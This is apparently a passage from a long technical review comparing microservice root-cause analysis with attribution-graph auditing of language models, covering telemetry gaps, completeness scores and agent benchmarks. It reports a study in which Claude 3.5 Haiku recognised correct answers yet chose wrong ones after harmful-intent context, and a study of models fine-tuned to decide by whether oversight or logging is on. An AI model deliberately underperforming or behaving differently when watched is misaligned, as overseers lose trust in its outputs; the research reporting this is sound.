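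A call without a parent doesn't prove that something broke, either. Dang and colleagues checked 1,088 such calls and found that only 15.6% were parts of a request that had lost its identifier. Another 53.3% were background jobs or work that developers had detached on purpose, and most of the rest came from mismatched settings. The researchers' repair agent distinguishes request work from background work by replaying requests on an unmodified copy of the service and comparing the result with an idle copy. A call that appears only when requests arrive belongs to those requests. Over 112 days of repairs, the share of calls with a break that needed fixing fell from 20.1% to 8.6%.

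### How a gap changes the ranking

In the earlier spectrum-scoring example, inventory appeared in 18 of the 20 slow traces and 2 of the 80 normal ones, and correctly ranked first. The table shows how the Ochiai scores change if some or all of inventory's spans are missing.

| Service | All spans recorded | Half of inventory's spans lost at random | No inventory spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontend | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
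| Cart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Inventory | 0.90 | 0.64 | not listed |

Without inventory spans, cart ranks first with the same score as before, and the list doesn't show that a stronger candidate is missing.

Random losses are less harmful. Inventory's score falls with the square root of the share of its spans that survive, so it stays in first place as long as at least about 31% of them survive. But real losses may not be random. A service that runs out of memory can crash before it sends its records, so the slow traces lose their inventory spans first. If only 4 of the 18 slow traces kept their inventory spans, while both normal traces kept theirs, inventory would score 0.37 and come last.

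The traces still show that cart's span lasts 3.0 seconds on a slow page, and that no recorded call accounts for 2.9 of them. The gap may come from a hidden call, but cart could also have spent that time on its own work. Alibaba's system reduces this ambiguity by having both the caller and the called service record most direct calls. If one record is lost, the other still shows the connection.

### A cause that raises no errors

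Fang and colleagues manually examined the 262 cases in their benchmark that at least 10 of 12 methods got wrong. Some methods were too slow or relied on false assumptions, but the problem was often in the telemetry. Some faults were in components that nobody monitored, such as databases. In other cases the sources contradicted each other, for example when a log contained an error but the trace marked the same request as successful. Other faults stopped the telemetry. Nezha, for instance, is designed for faults that make certain events more frequent, so when a service dies and its events stop, it treats their absence as normal.

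The older public benchmarks are no better. Fang and colleagues checked 737 cases and judged that 733 lacked at least one kind of telemetry needed for the diagnosis.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows several tools through a case in which the telemetry stops. The case comes from a benchmark called RCA-100 and involves a shop that, like the one in this example, has services named frontend, cart and inventory. Programs in this shop reach inventory through a named address, which is supposed to forward each call to a running copy of the service. In this case the address pointed to no copies, so cart's connections were refused. Inventory raised no errors because no calls reached it.

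| Record | Before the fault | During the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Refused connections to inventory in cart's log | 43 lines | 609 lines |
| Successful stock checks in cart's log | 3,205 lines | 0 lines |
| Cart's error rate | 0.017 | 0.325 |
| Requests reaching inventory | about 1,450 a minute | 109 in the first 30 seconds, then none |

The agent system mABC, running on the model GPT-6 Luna, started from an alert at the shop's entry point and followed the chain of calls down to frontend, where it compared the four operations that frontend calls. In the minute it looked at, only the operation in cart still received a call, and that call failed, so mABC named cart as the cause. It never made the same comparison at inventory, which was further down the chain. Doing so might not have helped, because a method that inspects only the calls a service receives can't detect a service that has stopped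 receiving them.

Deviation scoring did no better. The versions of N-Sigma and BARO that Bi and colleagues ran keep the sign of each deviation, so only metrics that rise can score highly. Inventory's request count, which fell, ranked second to last among 373 metrics. Ignoring the sign, as the earlier BARO formula does, would have ranked it higher. But that would also have raised any healthy service that received less work because of the failure. In the minute mABC examined, three of frontend's four operations also received no calls.

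The decisive evidence was in cart's log, where every entry for a refused connection included inventory's name. When Bi and colleagues gave Luna evidence that included these entries, it ranked inventory first in all three attempts. Flow-of-Action, which follows written procedures, also ran on Luna but named cart, because the procedure it had selected didn't include checking logs. The only signs that inventory was the cause were cart's records and the lack of data from inventory itself. This case doesn't settle whether such procedures help in general.

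Some tools are designed to use neighbours' records in this way. *Hybrid Root Cause Analysis for Partially Observable Microservices Based on Architecture Profiling* (Erakovic and Pahl) gives rules for systems without access to the machines' resource data. One rule attributes a sudden slowdown to a database if it affects every component that uses that database. Another attributes a slowdown to an overloaded processor if the affected components all share that processor.

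### Diagnosing without a service graph

TORAI, a localizer introduced in the paper of the same name, avoids the problem of an incomplete graph by working without building a graph. According to Pham, it first measures how far each service's metrics, logs and traces moved from normal, which gives each service three severity scores. It then groups services with similar scores and puts the most severe group first. Within each group, it ranks the services by running a causal search on their data. In the shop with the memory leak, the inventory service could rank first even without traces, because its memory use and error messages would still count toward its severity.

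Pham tested TORAI on 90 injected faults in each of three systems. Its Top@1 was 0.83 on Online Boutique, 0.84 on Sock Shop and 0.77 on Train Ticket. The Sock Shop result is the most relevant because none of that system's services have traces, so every fault was in a blind spot. Two rival methods that depend on traces couldn't run there.

However, these cases match the RE2 benchmark in systems, fault types and number, and the crude fixed-threshold detector mentioned earlier did about as well on RE2. On the 90 cases that Bi and colleagues drew from eight public datasets, TORAI's Top@1 was only 0.33. Avoiding the service graph removes one source of error, but the remaining evidence is still hard to interpret.

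When a whole source of data is missing, TORAI gives that source a severity score of 0, the same score it would give if nothing had changed. A service with no metrics, logs or traces would therefore look healthy.

### What error nodes measure

In an attribution graph, by contrast, error nodes keep "unknown" separate from "zero". Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to summarise how much of a graph depends on these nodes. Both are calculated from each node's influence on the output, summed over every path.

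The replacement score is the share of influence that starts in the prompt:

replacement = influence of tokens / (influence of tokens + influence of error nodes)

In the earlier toy graph for the Dallas prompt, the token "Dallas" had an influence of 0.85 on "Austin" and the error node had 0.15, so the replacement score is 0.85.

The completeness score asks what share of each node's direct input comes from something other than an error node. It then averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence:

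completeness = sum of (influence × share of input not from errors) / sum of influence

In the toy graph, "Austin" has a weight of 1 and gets none of its input directly from an error node. The Texas feature has an influence of 0.75 and gets 80% of its input from "Dallas". Completeness is therefore (1 + 0.75 × 0.8) / 1.75, or 0.91.

The completeness score can count a node as partly explained, whereas small errors accumulate from step to step in the replacement score. Suppose a chain has five steps, and each node gets 90% of its input from the node before it and 10% from an error node. Completeness is 0.90, but replacement is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 0.59. The Qwen3-8B-Base graphs described earlier had scores close to these. A reader who saw only the completeness score might think that little was missing, although about 40% of the influence had no known origin.

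Ameisen and colleagues give scores for an example prompt on their 18-layer research model:

| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| One per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two graphs account for almost the same share of each node's immediate input, but the cross-layer graph, which has shorter paths, traces far more of the answer back to the prompt.

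Pruning lowers the scores further, because the researchers count the removed nodes as errors too. For the acronym prompt mentioned earlier, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the default 55, and 0.58 with 27. This loss is the easiest to repair, because an auditor can reload the unpruned graph and look at what was cut. The auditor can't do this for transcoder error, since an error node has no features behind it.

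In one of their examples, someone asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a sentence with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. The graph contained features related to refusal, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't see what in the request had led to the refusal.

### Causes that the scores don't count

Neither score covers attention, which the graph takes as given, so completeness can be 1 even if the cause is missing. Ameisen and colleagues show this with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose option B, 1945. According to the graph, it answered "B" because of a feature that is active on text following "(B)". This is true but useless because it doesn't explain how the model picked out that option, which it did through attention.

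Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a case where such an omission would matter for safety. The researchers gave the same model 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, and it got all of them right. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%, slightly worse than guessing.

The model apparently still identified the right answers. A feature that marks correct answers was more active on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases. Normally, certain attention heads use this feature to find the right option and copy its letter forward. An attention head compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier position, and it copies more from the positions that match best. In the harmful context, a query feature associated with refusing and offering an alternative interacted with key features that detect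 harm. This lowered the heads' attention to the right option, often by enough that the model chose the wrong one.

Interventions support this account. Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. Changing only the queries of some heads in the middle layers had the same result, which is good evidence that the feature works through attention. But suppressing the harm-detection feature on the right option didn't reliably restore accuracy, although strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Anthropic asks readers to treat the whole study as preliminary.

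A graph with fixed attention could not show this cause, because it would have no edge for the refusal feature's effect on where the heads attended. It would start from the altered attention pattern and trace the wrong letter back to the wrong option. An auditor might conclude that the model had misidentified the answer, when it had identified the right one but withheld it.

Researchers have begun to add the missing part. A head's attention score before normalisation is a sum over pairs of features:

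attention score = sum of (query feature × key feature × weight of the pair)

Each term in the breakdown shows whether one pair of features raised or lowered the attention. Anthropic's study used this kind of breakdown with features from earlier work by Kamath and colleagues. The refusal and harm-detection pair stood out because its effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average of 1,000 random pairs. The difficulty is the number of pairs, since 100 active features at each of two positions give every head 10,000 pairs. Neuronpedia's graphs for Qwen3-1.7B already include attention nodes.

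The default graph also leaves out inactive features. When someone asks Claude 3.5 Haiku about Michael Jordan, features for a known person suppress features that would otherwise lead the model to say it can't answer. This suppression helps explain why the model answers, but the graph doesn't show the suppressed features. Comparing the graph with one for Michael Batkin, an invented person, revealed them because they stay active for unknown names. Without that comparison, an auditor would have to search tens of millions of inactive features.

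The suppressed features resemble inventory after its calls stopped. In both cases, something that normally happens did not, and only a comparison with a normal case reveals the absence.

### When to answer "not determined"

An error node in a circuit graph shows how much influence is unexplained and at which layer and token it enters, but not what it represents. Most service graphs have nothing like this. Alibaba's numbered calls come closest, because a gap in the numbers proves that a call is missing and often shows where it belonged. A circuit auditor therefore often has a better idea of how much its graph leaves out than a localizer does, and it should report that amount.

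The amount of influence carried by error nodes matters most when two explanations compete. Suppose one route through the graph carries 35% of the influence on the output, a second carries 25%, and error nodes carry nearly all the rest. If just over a quarter of that hidden influence belonged to the second route, it would overtake the first. An auditor can't tell from the graph alone whether this is so, and should answer "not determined" unless an intervention settles the question. Swapping in features from another prompt, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas and California, could settle it by producing the specific new answer that one explanation predicts. This rule is a suggestion and needs testing before anyone relies on a particular threshold.

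Even when a graph scores high, an agent should answer "undetermined" if the question concerns something the scores don't cover. If the graph shows only that the model copied an option's letter, the agent can report that the answer came from option B, but the reason for choosing B remains undetermined until someone examines the attention. A graph without a refusal feature doesn't rule out refusal, since the feature may have acted through attention.

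In either field, a tool's report is more useful if it includes where the investigation stopped. In the inventory case, mABC could have reported that cart was failing and that it had not checked the services cart depends on. An engineer would then have known where to look next. Benchmarks do little to encourage such reports. In the scoring that Bi and colleagues use, a case without an answer gets zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing doesn't lower a tool's score.

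## Does following the graph or a fixed procedure improve the diagnosis?

Missing calls can make a service graph misleading, and even a complete graph is useful only if it improves the diagnosis. The same is true of the written procedures that many diagnostic agents follow. In software, careful comparisons have found no clear benefit from either. On circuits, a small comparison favours a fixed procedure over an agent that chooses its own steps, and there seems to be no published test of whether the edges of an attribution graph help an agent.

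### The same network with and without its neighbours

A localizer that uses a graph usually differs from its rivals in size, training and input data as well, so a difference in their scores reveals little about the graph. Buljić (2026), in *Does Graph Structure Earn Its Place in Microservice Root-Cause Analysis?*, isolated the graph by training two neural networks that differ in a single term. Both build up a numerical description of each service, layer by layer, and turn it into a suspicion score. In one of them, each layer also adds information from the service's neighbours in the graph:

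neighbour term = W × (average of the neighbours' descriptions)

Here *W* is a matrix that the network learns. The other network lacks this term and is otherwise identical.

The data were the 375 injected faults in RE1, the earliest part of the benchmark by Pham and colleagues. Buljić divided them into six groups, or folds, and tested the networks on each fold after training them on the other five. The score was Avg@5, the average of Top@1 through Top@5. The graph network scored 0.867 with the neighbour term and 0.862 without it. A plainer network with no graph and about a sixth as many parameters scored 0.864. The graph network with the neighbour term did better than the plainer one in three folds and worse in the other three, with differences from +0.022 to −0.012. That variation could hide a gain of one or two hundredths, but a large gain is unlikely.

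An earlier version of the analysis drew a new random split for each run instead of using separate folds, so any two test sets shared about a third of their cases. The difference between the graph network and the plainer one then looked statistically significant (p = 0.031), but with separate folds it was not (p = 0.844). Buljić also found a bug in an early version that kept all neighbour information from reaching the faulty service. The resulting scores looked exactly like evidence that graphs don't help, so anyone who reports such a result should first check that the network receives the graph.

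The main limitation is the graphs, neither of which recorded which service called which, so the study doesn't test localizers that follow calls. RE1 doesn't include a service graph, so Buljić linked services whose metrics rose and fell together. A second test, on 90 Sock Shop cases from RE2, used a real graph of which services shared a machine. That graph suits faults such as an overloaded processor, but every network had a Top@1 between 0.963 and 0.978, which left almost no room for improvement.

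Buljić expected the graph to be most useful when the faulty service stops reporting, since other services on the same machine might still help identify it. In a simulation that removed all of the faulty service's telemetry, the network without neighbours scored 0.104, compared with 0.056 with the correlation graph and zero with the real machine graph. The study kept only overall scores for this test, so these differences may be noise, but they don't support the idea.

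These results may also depend on easy cases, in which data from a faulty service's neighbours adds little to the diagnosis. But even on the harder benchmark by Fang and colleagues, the best method that follows calls between services barely beat BARO, which doesn't use those calls.

### A ranker that never looks at the failure

Buljić also built a ranker that puts the services Pham and colleagues broke in the training cases at the top of its list, without using any telemetry. It scored an Avg@5 of 0.488, compared with 0.137 for a random ranking, and placed the true cause among the first five suspects in 99.7% of cases. This worked because Pham and colleagues had injected faults into only five services in each system, although between 12 and 70 services produced telemetry.

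Guessing at random among those five services would score 0.60 on average. The ranker probably scored lower because the researchers broke each of the five equally often, so the services it had seen most often in training were the rarest in the test.

When Buljić trained on two systems and tested on the third, the names of the broken services were no longer any help:

| Method | Avg@5, same systems | Avg@5, unseen system |
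|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.137 | 0.146 |
| Ranker without telemetry | 0.488 | 0.192 |
| Rule that picks the largest deviation | 0.797 | 0.797 |
| Plain network, no graph | 0.864 | 0.671 |
| Graph network without the neighbour term | 0.862 | 0.512 |
| Graph network | 0.867 | 0.613 |

All three trained networks lost accuracy on the unseen system, while a simple deviation rule lost none and beat them all. Buljić hypothesizes that the networks partly learn which services tend to fail in this benchmark.

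A further model adds up three parts for each service, which makes it easier to see where a score comes from: how often researchers broke the service in the training cases, the evidence in its own telemetry, and information from the graph. On familiar systems, the full model scored 0.915. It scored 0.850 without the first part and 0.853 with the telemetry evidence alone, so the graph contributed nothing. On unseen systems, adding the graph to the telemetry evidence raised the score from 0.673 to 0.747. The neighbour term also helped there, by 0.101. These are the study's most encouraging results for graphs, but they come from only three systems, too few for any statistical test to confirm them. Both scores were still below the deviation rule's 0.797.

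### Scripted agents against simple harnesses

A language model agent doesn't have to learn to use a graph from a few hundred cases. It may already know how faults spread, and if so, a detailed procedure could hinder it. Bi and colleagues compared the two approaches on their 90 cases from eight public datasets.

The study tested three simple harnesses. The one-shot harness gives the model a large package of evidence in a single call. The SQL agent lets the model query the raw telemetry as a database, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lets it write and run its own analysis programs. The study also tested five published agents whose code sets part of the investigation in advance, and seven methods that don't use a language model. The language models were GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5.

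The simple harnesses had a Top@1 of 65% to 77%, compared with 16% to 53% for the published agents and 6% to 39% for the other methods. A random guess would be right 5.5% of the time.

| Method | What the program fixes | Prescribed-call ratio | Top@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex* | Nothing | 0 | 77.2% |
| SQL agent | Nothing | 0 | 72.8% |
| One-shot | The evidence the model sees | 0 | 65.3% |
| Flow-of-Action | The steps of each written procedure | 0.51 | 53.3% |
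| RCAgent | Some analysis and summary steps | 0.35 | 49.3% |
| RCA-Agent | Summaries and final reports | 0.29 | 43.3% |
| N-Sigma | Everything (no language model) | – | 38.9% |
| DecompRCA | The list of suspects, which the model reorders | 1.00 | 28.5% |
| mABC* | The agents' roles and the voting | at least 0.10 | 15.6% |

*Average of two models. Codex did not run on Claude Haiku 5.5, and mABC did not run on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

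The prescribed-call ratio measures how much of an investigation the program dictates:

ratio = calls the program makes whatever the model decides / all calls to the model

Bi and colleagues calculate it for each case and average it over cases and models. In Flow-of-Action, the program calls a judge after every procedure, whether or not the main agent requests one.

The ratio separates the simple harnesses from the published agents, but it doesn't predict accuracy among the published agents. Flow-of-Action has a higher ratio than RCA-Agent and is also more accurate. The ratio also depends partly on definitions. One-shot and DecompRCA each make a single call, but One-shot has a ratio of 0 because the model receives the whole task, while DecompRCA has a ratio of 1 because the model only reorders a list.

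Bi and colleagues point out that the ratio doesn't show that fixing the steps causes the lower accuracy. Testing that would require removing the fixed steps from one agent and leaving everything else unchanged. The published agents had other problems. RCA-Agent's released code discards very long outputs, so Luna lost 16% of its execution steps. DecompRCA's program left the true cause off its list of suspects in 42% of cases, so the model could not rank it first.

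Flow-of-Action was also at a disadvantage. Its designers assumed that each alert would name the type of fault, which determines the procedure. Bi and colleagues withheld the type because it would give away too much of the answer, so Luna used a generic procedure in 69 of the 90 cases. That procedure, which doesn't read logs, missed the inventory failure. But a generic procedure isn't always harmful. Luna used it in 10 of the 12 cases from the dataset that includes the inventory failure, and Flow-of-Action still averaged 72% on those 12 cases, compared with 67% for Codex.

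The one-shot result also complicates the case for letting a model investigate freely. Fixed rules chose everything the one-shot model read, yet it beat the best published agent by an average of 12 percentage points. The rules gave it metrics, traces, logs and events, usually more than 200,000 tokens in total. Plausibly, a program can safely choose the evidence if it chooses broadly, and the published agents did worse because they saw too little. Letting the model choose its own evidence added another 8 to 12 points. But in the circuit study by Haklay and colleagues, an agent that chose its own experiments did no better than a one-shot prompt.

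### What a stronger model changes

Bi and colleagues ran the SQL agent and Codex three times each on Luna and on a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol. With Sol, the share of cases that an agent solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points, while the share it solved in some attempts but not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. Sol was mainly more reliable, since Luna could already solve most of the same cases in at least one attempt.

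More reasoning time had a smaller effect. In the runs compared, it made the agents issue more queries and take 1.5 to 4 times as long, but the extra queries seldom changed the answer, and the gain was 2 to 4 points.

Codex scored 62%, 69% and 76% in its three runs on Luna, so a comparison that runs each agent once on a weaker model could rank two similar agents in the wrong order. Codex and the SQL agent beat the best published agent by 14 to 24 points, depending on the model, and the lead was statistically significant on every model tested. All the models date from 2026, so the results don't show whether fixed procedures helped the earlier, weaker models that many of those procedures were designed for.

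### A fixed loop that did better on circuits

Khan and colleagues got a different result on circuits when they compared HyVE with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. Both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and received the same information. HyVE's program makes the agent observe each component, form a hypothesis and test it, while Claude Code could work in any order and stop at any point.

The test used 31 small artificial networks with 55 components whose roles the researchers knew from the programs the networks implement. One network calculates the running share of tokens that are "x". Its MLP detects each "x", and an attention head averages the results. The agents had to describe each component, give it one of five labels, such as "indicator" or "aggregator", and work out what the whole network does.

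HyVE labelled and described components better than Claude Code, but the two agents tied at 0.767 on the overall task. Claude Code tested a component by changing it in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other 4 it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network. This helps explain the tie, since a few inputs and outputs can be enough to recognise a running average, but it is much harder to tell from them which component does what.

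HyVE's lead may not come entirely from its loop. Its code ran without errors 94% of the time, compared with 69% for Claude Code, so some of Claude Code's experiments may have failed for technical reasons. Khan and colleagues also tested the loop more directly by removing parts of it, using all 84 networks in their benchmark:

| HyVE with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Correct labels | Correct task descriptions |
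|---|---|---|
| Full loop | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| No observation stage | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| No testing stage | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Removing either stage made the task descriptions worse for all four language models tested, by 1 to 18 percentage points. This is better evidence of cause than the prescribed-call ratio, because only one part of the agent changed. However, removing a stage also removes the evidence it would have collected, so the result shows that observing and testing are useful, but not that a program has to force the agent to do them.

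### Why the two results may differ

Nobody has tested why fixed steps went with worse results in one field and better results in the other. The following explanations are inferences.

The most likely explanation is that the procedures specify different things. Flow-of-Action's procedure determines which data the agent reads, and it fails if the evidence is somewhere else. HyVE requires the agent to run an experiment, but lets it choose the experiment and write the code. The prescribed-call ratio would count both as restrictions. For an auditor, a rule that requires changing something before answering is probably safer than one that prescribes which features to look at and in what order.

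The agents also differed in whether they could run experiments. Bi and colleagues gave their agents recordings of past failures, so an agent free to choose its own steps had no interventions to skip. Claude Code could experiment on a working network but often didn't. A required test is more valuable when an agent can run it but could also produce a convincing answer without it.

The variety of cases may matter too. The 90 software failures range from bad configurations to overloaded machines, and one procedure is unlikely to suit them all. In a small artificial network, every component has a definite role, and the same loop can investigate each one. HyVE's advantage might shrink on a large language model, where an auditor must first choose which of many features to test.

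Finally, Claude Sonnet 4.6 is older than Claude Haiku 5.5, the Claude model in the software comparison. A newer model might run the necessary interventions without a program that forces it to. A simple check would be to rerun Claude Code with one added instruction saying that it must test every explanation with an intervention. If Claude Code then did as well as HyVE, the rest of HyVE's loop would matter less. Bi and colleagues suggest something similar for software, which is to offer the model procedures as optional guidance.

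### What a comparison without a graph can establish

Tan and colleagues conclude that agents reading attribution graphs offer a practical route to automated interpretability, because Circuit Oracle did well against methods that don't use the graph. The results support this for the system as a whole, but they can't show how much the graph's edges contribute. Buljić's study was designed to avoid this kind of comparison between whole systems. Some of Circuit Oracle's tasks may not need edges, since an agent might uncover a secret word just by finding a feature whose label contains it.

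Two studies come closer to isolating the value of a tool. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the small model Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. One rule makes the answer depend on the level of oversight, whether logging is on, and the estimated risk. GPT-5.1 had to infer the rule from ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of an interpretability tool. GPT-4.1 then applied the proposed rule to new cases.

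For models that hadn't learned to explain their decisions, predictions were correct 75.0% of the time without a tool and 73.3% with circuit tracing. The margins of error were above two points, so this difference isn't reliable. Relevance patching, which estimates how much each input field affected the decision, raised accuracy to 79.7%, so the test could detect a useful tool. Zhong and colleagues found that most of the other tools' outputs mainly reflected which fields and values were in the prompt, rather than which ones mattered to the decision.

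This is a warning for circuit auditors but not a direct test of them, because GPT-5.1 received a fixed output and couldn't move through the graph, ask for more detail or change a feature. The transcoders also came from a public collection for Gemma models and may have missed some of what the fine-tuning added.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript of another model's behaviour and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would alter that behaviour. Some copies of Claude could also make five calls to a tool that reads the other model's activations. None of the three tools tested improved the predictions. Their output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them, so Claude had to guess the connection.

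An attribution graph might do better here, because its edges estimate that connection. But the edges can help only if they are accurate enough and the agent uses them well.

### The missing control

Researchers could test whether edges help by giving the same agent the same questions with the true graph, with a shuffled graph and with no graph. The agent would have the same feature labels, activations, intervention tools, and limits on calls and tokens in all three conditions. No published study appears to have run this test with an agent that moves through an attribution graph.

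The shuffled graph has to look realistic, because an agent that noticed an edge from a late layer back to an early one might ignore the whole graph. It would be better to swap the sources of edges among nodes in the same layer and leave the labels, activations and edge strengths unchanged. In the Dallas graph, the strong edge into "Austin" might then come from a punctuation feature instead of the Texas feature. An agent that still reported the route from Dallas through Texas to "Austin" must have relied on the labels, interventions or what it already knew about Texas.

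Information about the true edges can also leak into the other conditions, because many tools order and prune features by their influence, which depends on the edges. Researchers should therefore give all three agents the same features in an order that doesn't depend on influence. The experiment would then test whether reading edges helps, since all three agents would benefit equally from pruning with the true edges.

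Several outcomes are possible:

| Outcome | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The true graph does best | The edges helped |
| The true and shuffled graphs tie, and both beat no graph | Having a graph changed how the agent searched, but the particular edges didn't matter |
| The true graph and no graph tie, and both beat the shuffled one | The agent relied on the edges, but the true ones added nothing it couldn't find another way |
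| All three tie | The agent ignored the edges, or the questions didn't require them |

Researchers need the shuffled graph to distinguish the first two outcomes. If they compared only the true graph with no graph, they might credit the edges with an improvement that came from a more systematic search.

The questions also have to depend on the route through the network. HyVE and Claude Code tied when they only had to describe the overall task, and a test that scored only such descriptions could miss a benefit from edges. It would be better to ask which intermediate feature carried the answer, or how suppressing that feature would change the output. The researchers can check the answer to the second question by running the intervention.

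Each question should appear in all three conditions, with several attempts in each. Averaging each question's attempts before comparing conditions would avoid counting repeated runs as independent evidence, an error that Buljić also found and corrected. Running all three conditions with and without a required intervention would also show whether a fixed step helps an agent that already has a graph. The software version needs no new tools, because anyone with the 90 cases could shuffle the recorded calls between services and run the SQL agent again.

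## Can an agent name the right cause without having traced it?

Yes, and it happens often. An agent can pick the right service because that service has the most striking errors, without working out how the fault reached the customer. Cai, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis*, call this "keyword luck" and point out that a benchmark scores it the same as sound reasoning if the answer key contains only the faulty component. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a similar finding about coding agents, where between 0.5% and 23.2% of the runs that passed a software test, depending on the model, reached the right answer through chaotic or unverified steps.

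### Following a known fault forward

In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 500 failures that also checks the route from cause to symptom. The dataset's description, *OpenRCA2 v1 (500 cases, 2026-05-02 snapshot)* (2026), lists 314 failures from Train Ticket, 132 from a hotel booking system and 54 from OpenTelemetry's demonstration shop. The longest path in a typical case passes through three services, and the longest in any case passes through nine.

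Because the researchers caused each failure themselves, their labelling method, PAVE, can start from the known fault and check each effect in turn until it reaches the symptom. In the small online shop, PAVE would start with the memory leak in inventory and check whether inventory slowed down after the injection, compared with the healthy period before it. It would then check whether cart, which calls inventory, slowed down next, followed by the frontend. If the telemetry supports every step, the route from inventory through cart to the frontend becomes the verified path.

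Working backward from a symptom to its cause is harder than tracing a known fault forward. An engineer who starts from a slow page has to choose among everything that could have slowed it, while someone who already knows the fault only has to check whether each expected effect occurred. PAVE needs to know the fault in advance, so it can't diagnose a live outage, but it can provide an answer key for tools that try. Injecting the fault guarantees only the start of the path. Each later link is inferred from telemetry, so a service that happened to slow down at the same time could be included by mistake.

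Fang, Yang and colleagues tested 11 language models. These are the averages:

| What the agent got right | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| At least one true cause | 76.0% |
| At least one true cause, with a verified path from it to the symptom | 61.5% |
| Exactly the true causes, with none missing and none added | 20.7% |

In about a fifth of the cases where an agent named a true cause, it didn't connect that cause to the symptom by a verified path. The researchers call this an ungrounded diagnosis. The agent may have guessed, or it may have followed the right evidence and then described the path badly, and an engineer who receives the report can't tell which.

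### Why 20.7% doesn't contradict higher scores

The lowest figure doesn't necessarily conflict with the Top@1 of 65% to 77% that Bi and colleagues measured for simple harnesses, because the two scores measure different things. Top@1 depends only on the first suspect, and 87 of the 90 cases in that study had a single cause. To recover the exact set, an agent must find every cause and name nothing else.

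One failure in OpenRCA 2.0 has two faulty services, geo and profile. An agent that names only geo gets full credit under Top@1 but fails the exact test, and so does an agent that names geo, profile and a healthy third service. The three averages don't show how many agents failed by missing a faulty service and how many by naming a healthy one.

The 76.0% figure is the most comparable to Top@1, although an agent that names several services has more than one chance to be right. It is also an average over 11 models running the same agent design, so the weaker models lower it.

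The original OpenRCA benchmark was strict in another way. It asked for some combination of the faulty component, the time of the fault and the reason for it, and gave credit only if every requested item was correct. The best model in the original study solved 11.3% of cases. In *EviRCA*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) reached 40.6% and 43.9% with two language models by having ordinary code extract the abnormal readings first. They argue that a pass-or-fail score can't distinguish an agent that never found the evidence from one that found it and misjudged it. In their own system, the main problem was misjudging the evidence after finding it.

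### The right service with the wrong links

Lu and colleagues looked more closely at what agents do during an investigation. They took 500 cases from the harder Train Ticket benchmark described earlier and labelled the path of each fault. Two reviewers checked every path and agreed 97.4% of the time on whether to accept it. The researchers ran nine agents on the model Qwen3.5-Plus and ran one of them, ThinkDepth.ai, again on Claude Sonnet 4.6, for a total of 5,000 runs.

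At the end of each run, the agent named a root cause and drew a graph of how the fault had spread. Lu and colleagues compared its links with the true ones using the F1 score:

link score = 2 × links in both graphs / (links in the agent's graph + links in the true graph)

Suppose the fault spread from inventory to cart and from cart to the frontend, but the agent reports that it spread from inventory to cart and from inventory directly to the frontend. One of the two links matches, so the link score is 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5. Scoring the services the same way would give 1, because the agent found all three.

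The table gives both scores for runs that named a true cause.

| Agent | Model | Runs that named a true cause | Service score in those runs | Link score in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mABC | Qwen3.5-Plus | 42.6% | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| TaskWeaver | Qwen3.5-Plus | 65.2% | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Claude Code | Qwen3.5-Plus | 79.6% | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| ThinkDepth.ai | Qwen3.5-Plus | 79.2% | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| ThinkDepth.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0% | 0.82 | 0.67 |

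Even when the diagnosis was right, no agent had a link score above 0.67. Switching ThinkDepth.ai to Claude made it name a true cause much more often but hardly changed how well it reconstructed the links. Some of the missing links may be side branches that an engineer wouldn't need for the repair. But the agents didn't have to support their links with a query, so some of the correct links may be guesses.

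The stronger model did help when the cause was far from the symptom. With Qwen3.5-Plus, ThinkDepth.ai's accuracy fell from 85.5% when the fault was two steps away to 57.1% when it was five steps away. With Claude, it fell only from 88.2% to 85.7%.

### What failed runs had in common

Failed runs were usually longer than successful ones. On Qwen3.5-Plus, ThinkDepth.ai averaged 51 rounds of queries when it was wrong and 43 when it was right. In failed runs, agents more often queried services the fault hadn't affected or ran queries that returned no data. In successful runs, they stayed closer to the true path and used each query's results to choose the next query.

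The two models also searched differently. Claude followed up at least some of the relevant evidence from the previous query in 54.3% of rounds, compared with 24.9% for Qwen3.5-Plus. It checked a named component's memory, processor or other resource use in 82.8% of runs, compared with 16.6% for Qwen3.5-Plus. This fits their accuracy on resource faults, which was 94% for Claude and 75% for Qwen3.5-Plus.

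Two of the researchers then went through all 154 of ThinkDepth.ai's wrong diagnoses and recorded the errors in each. A run could contain several.

| Error | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (50 failures) | Qwen3.5-Plus (104 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't test a claimed link between two services | 54% | 68% |
| Didn't compare the failure with a healthy period | 26% | 52% |
| Didn't check the resources of a named component | 34% | 64% |
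| Took silence or missing data as a sign of health | 30% | 44% |
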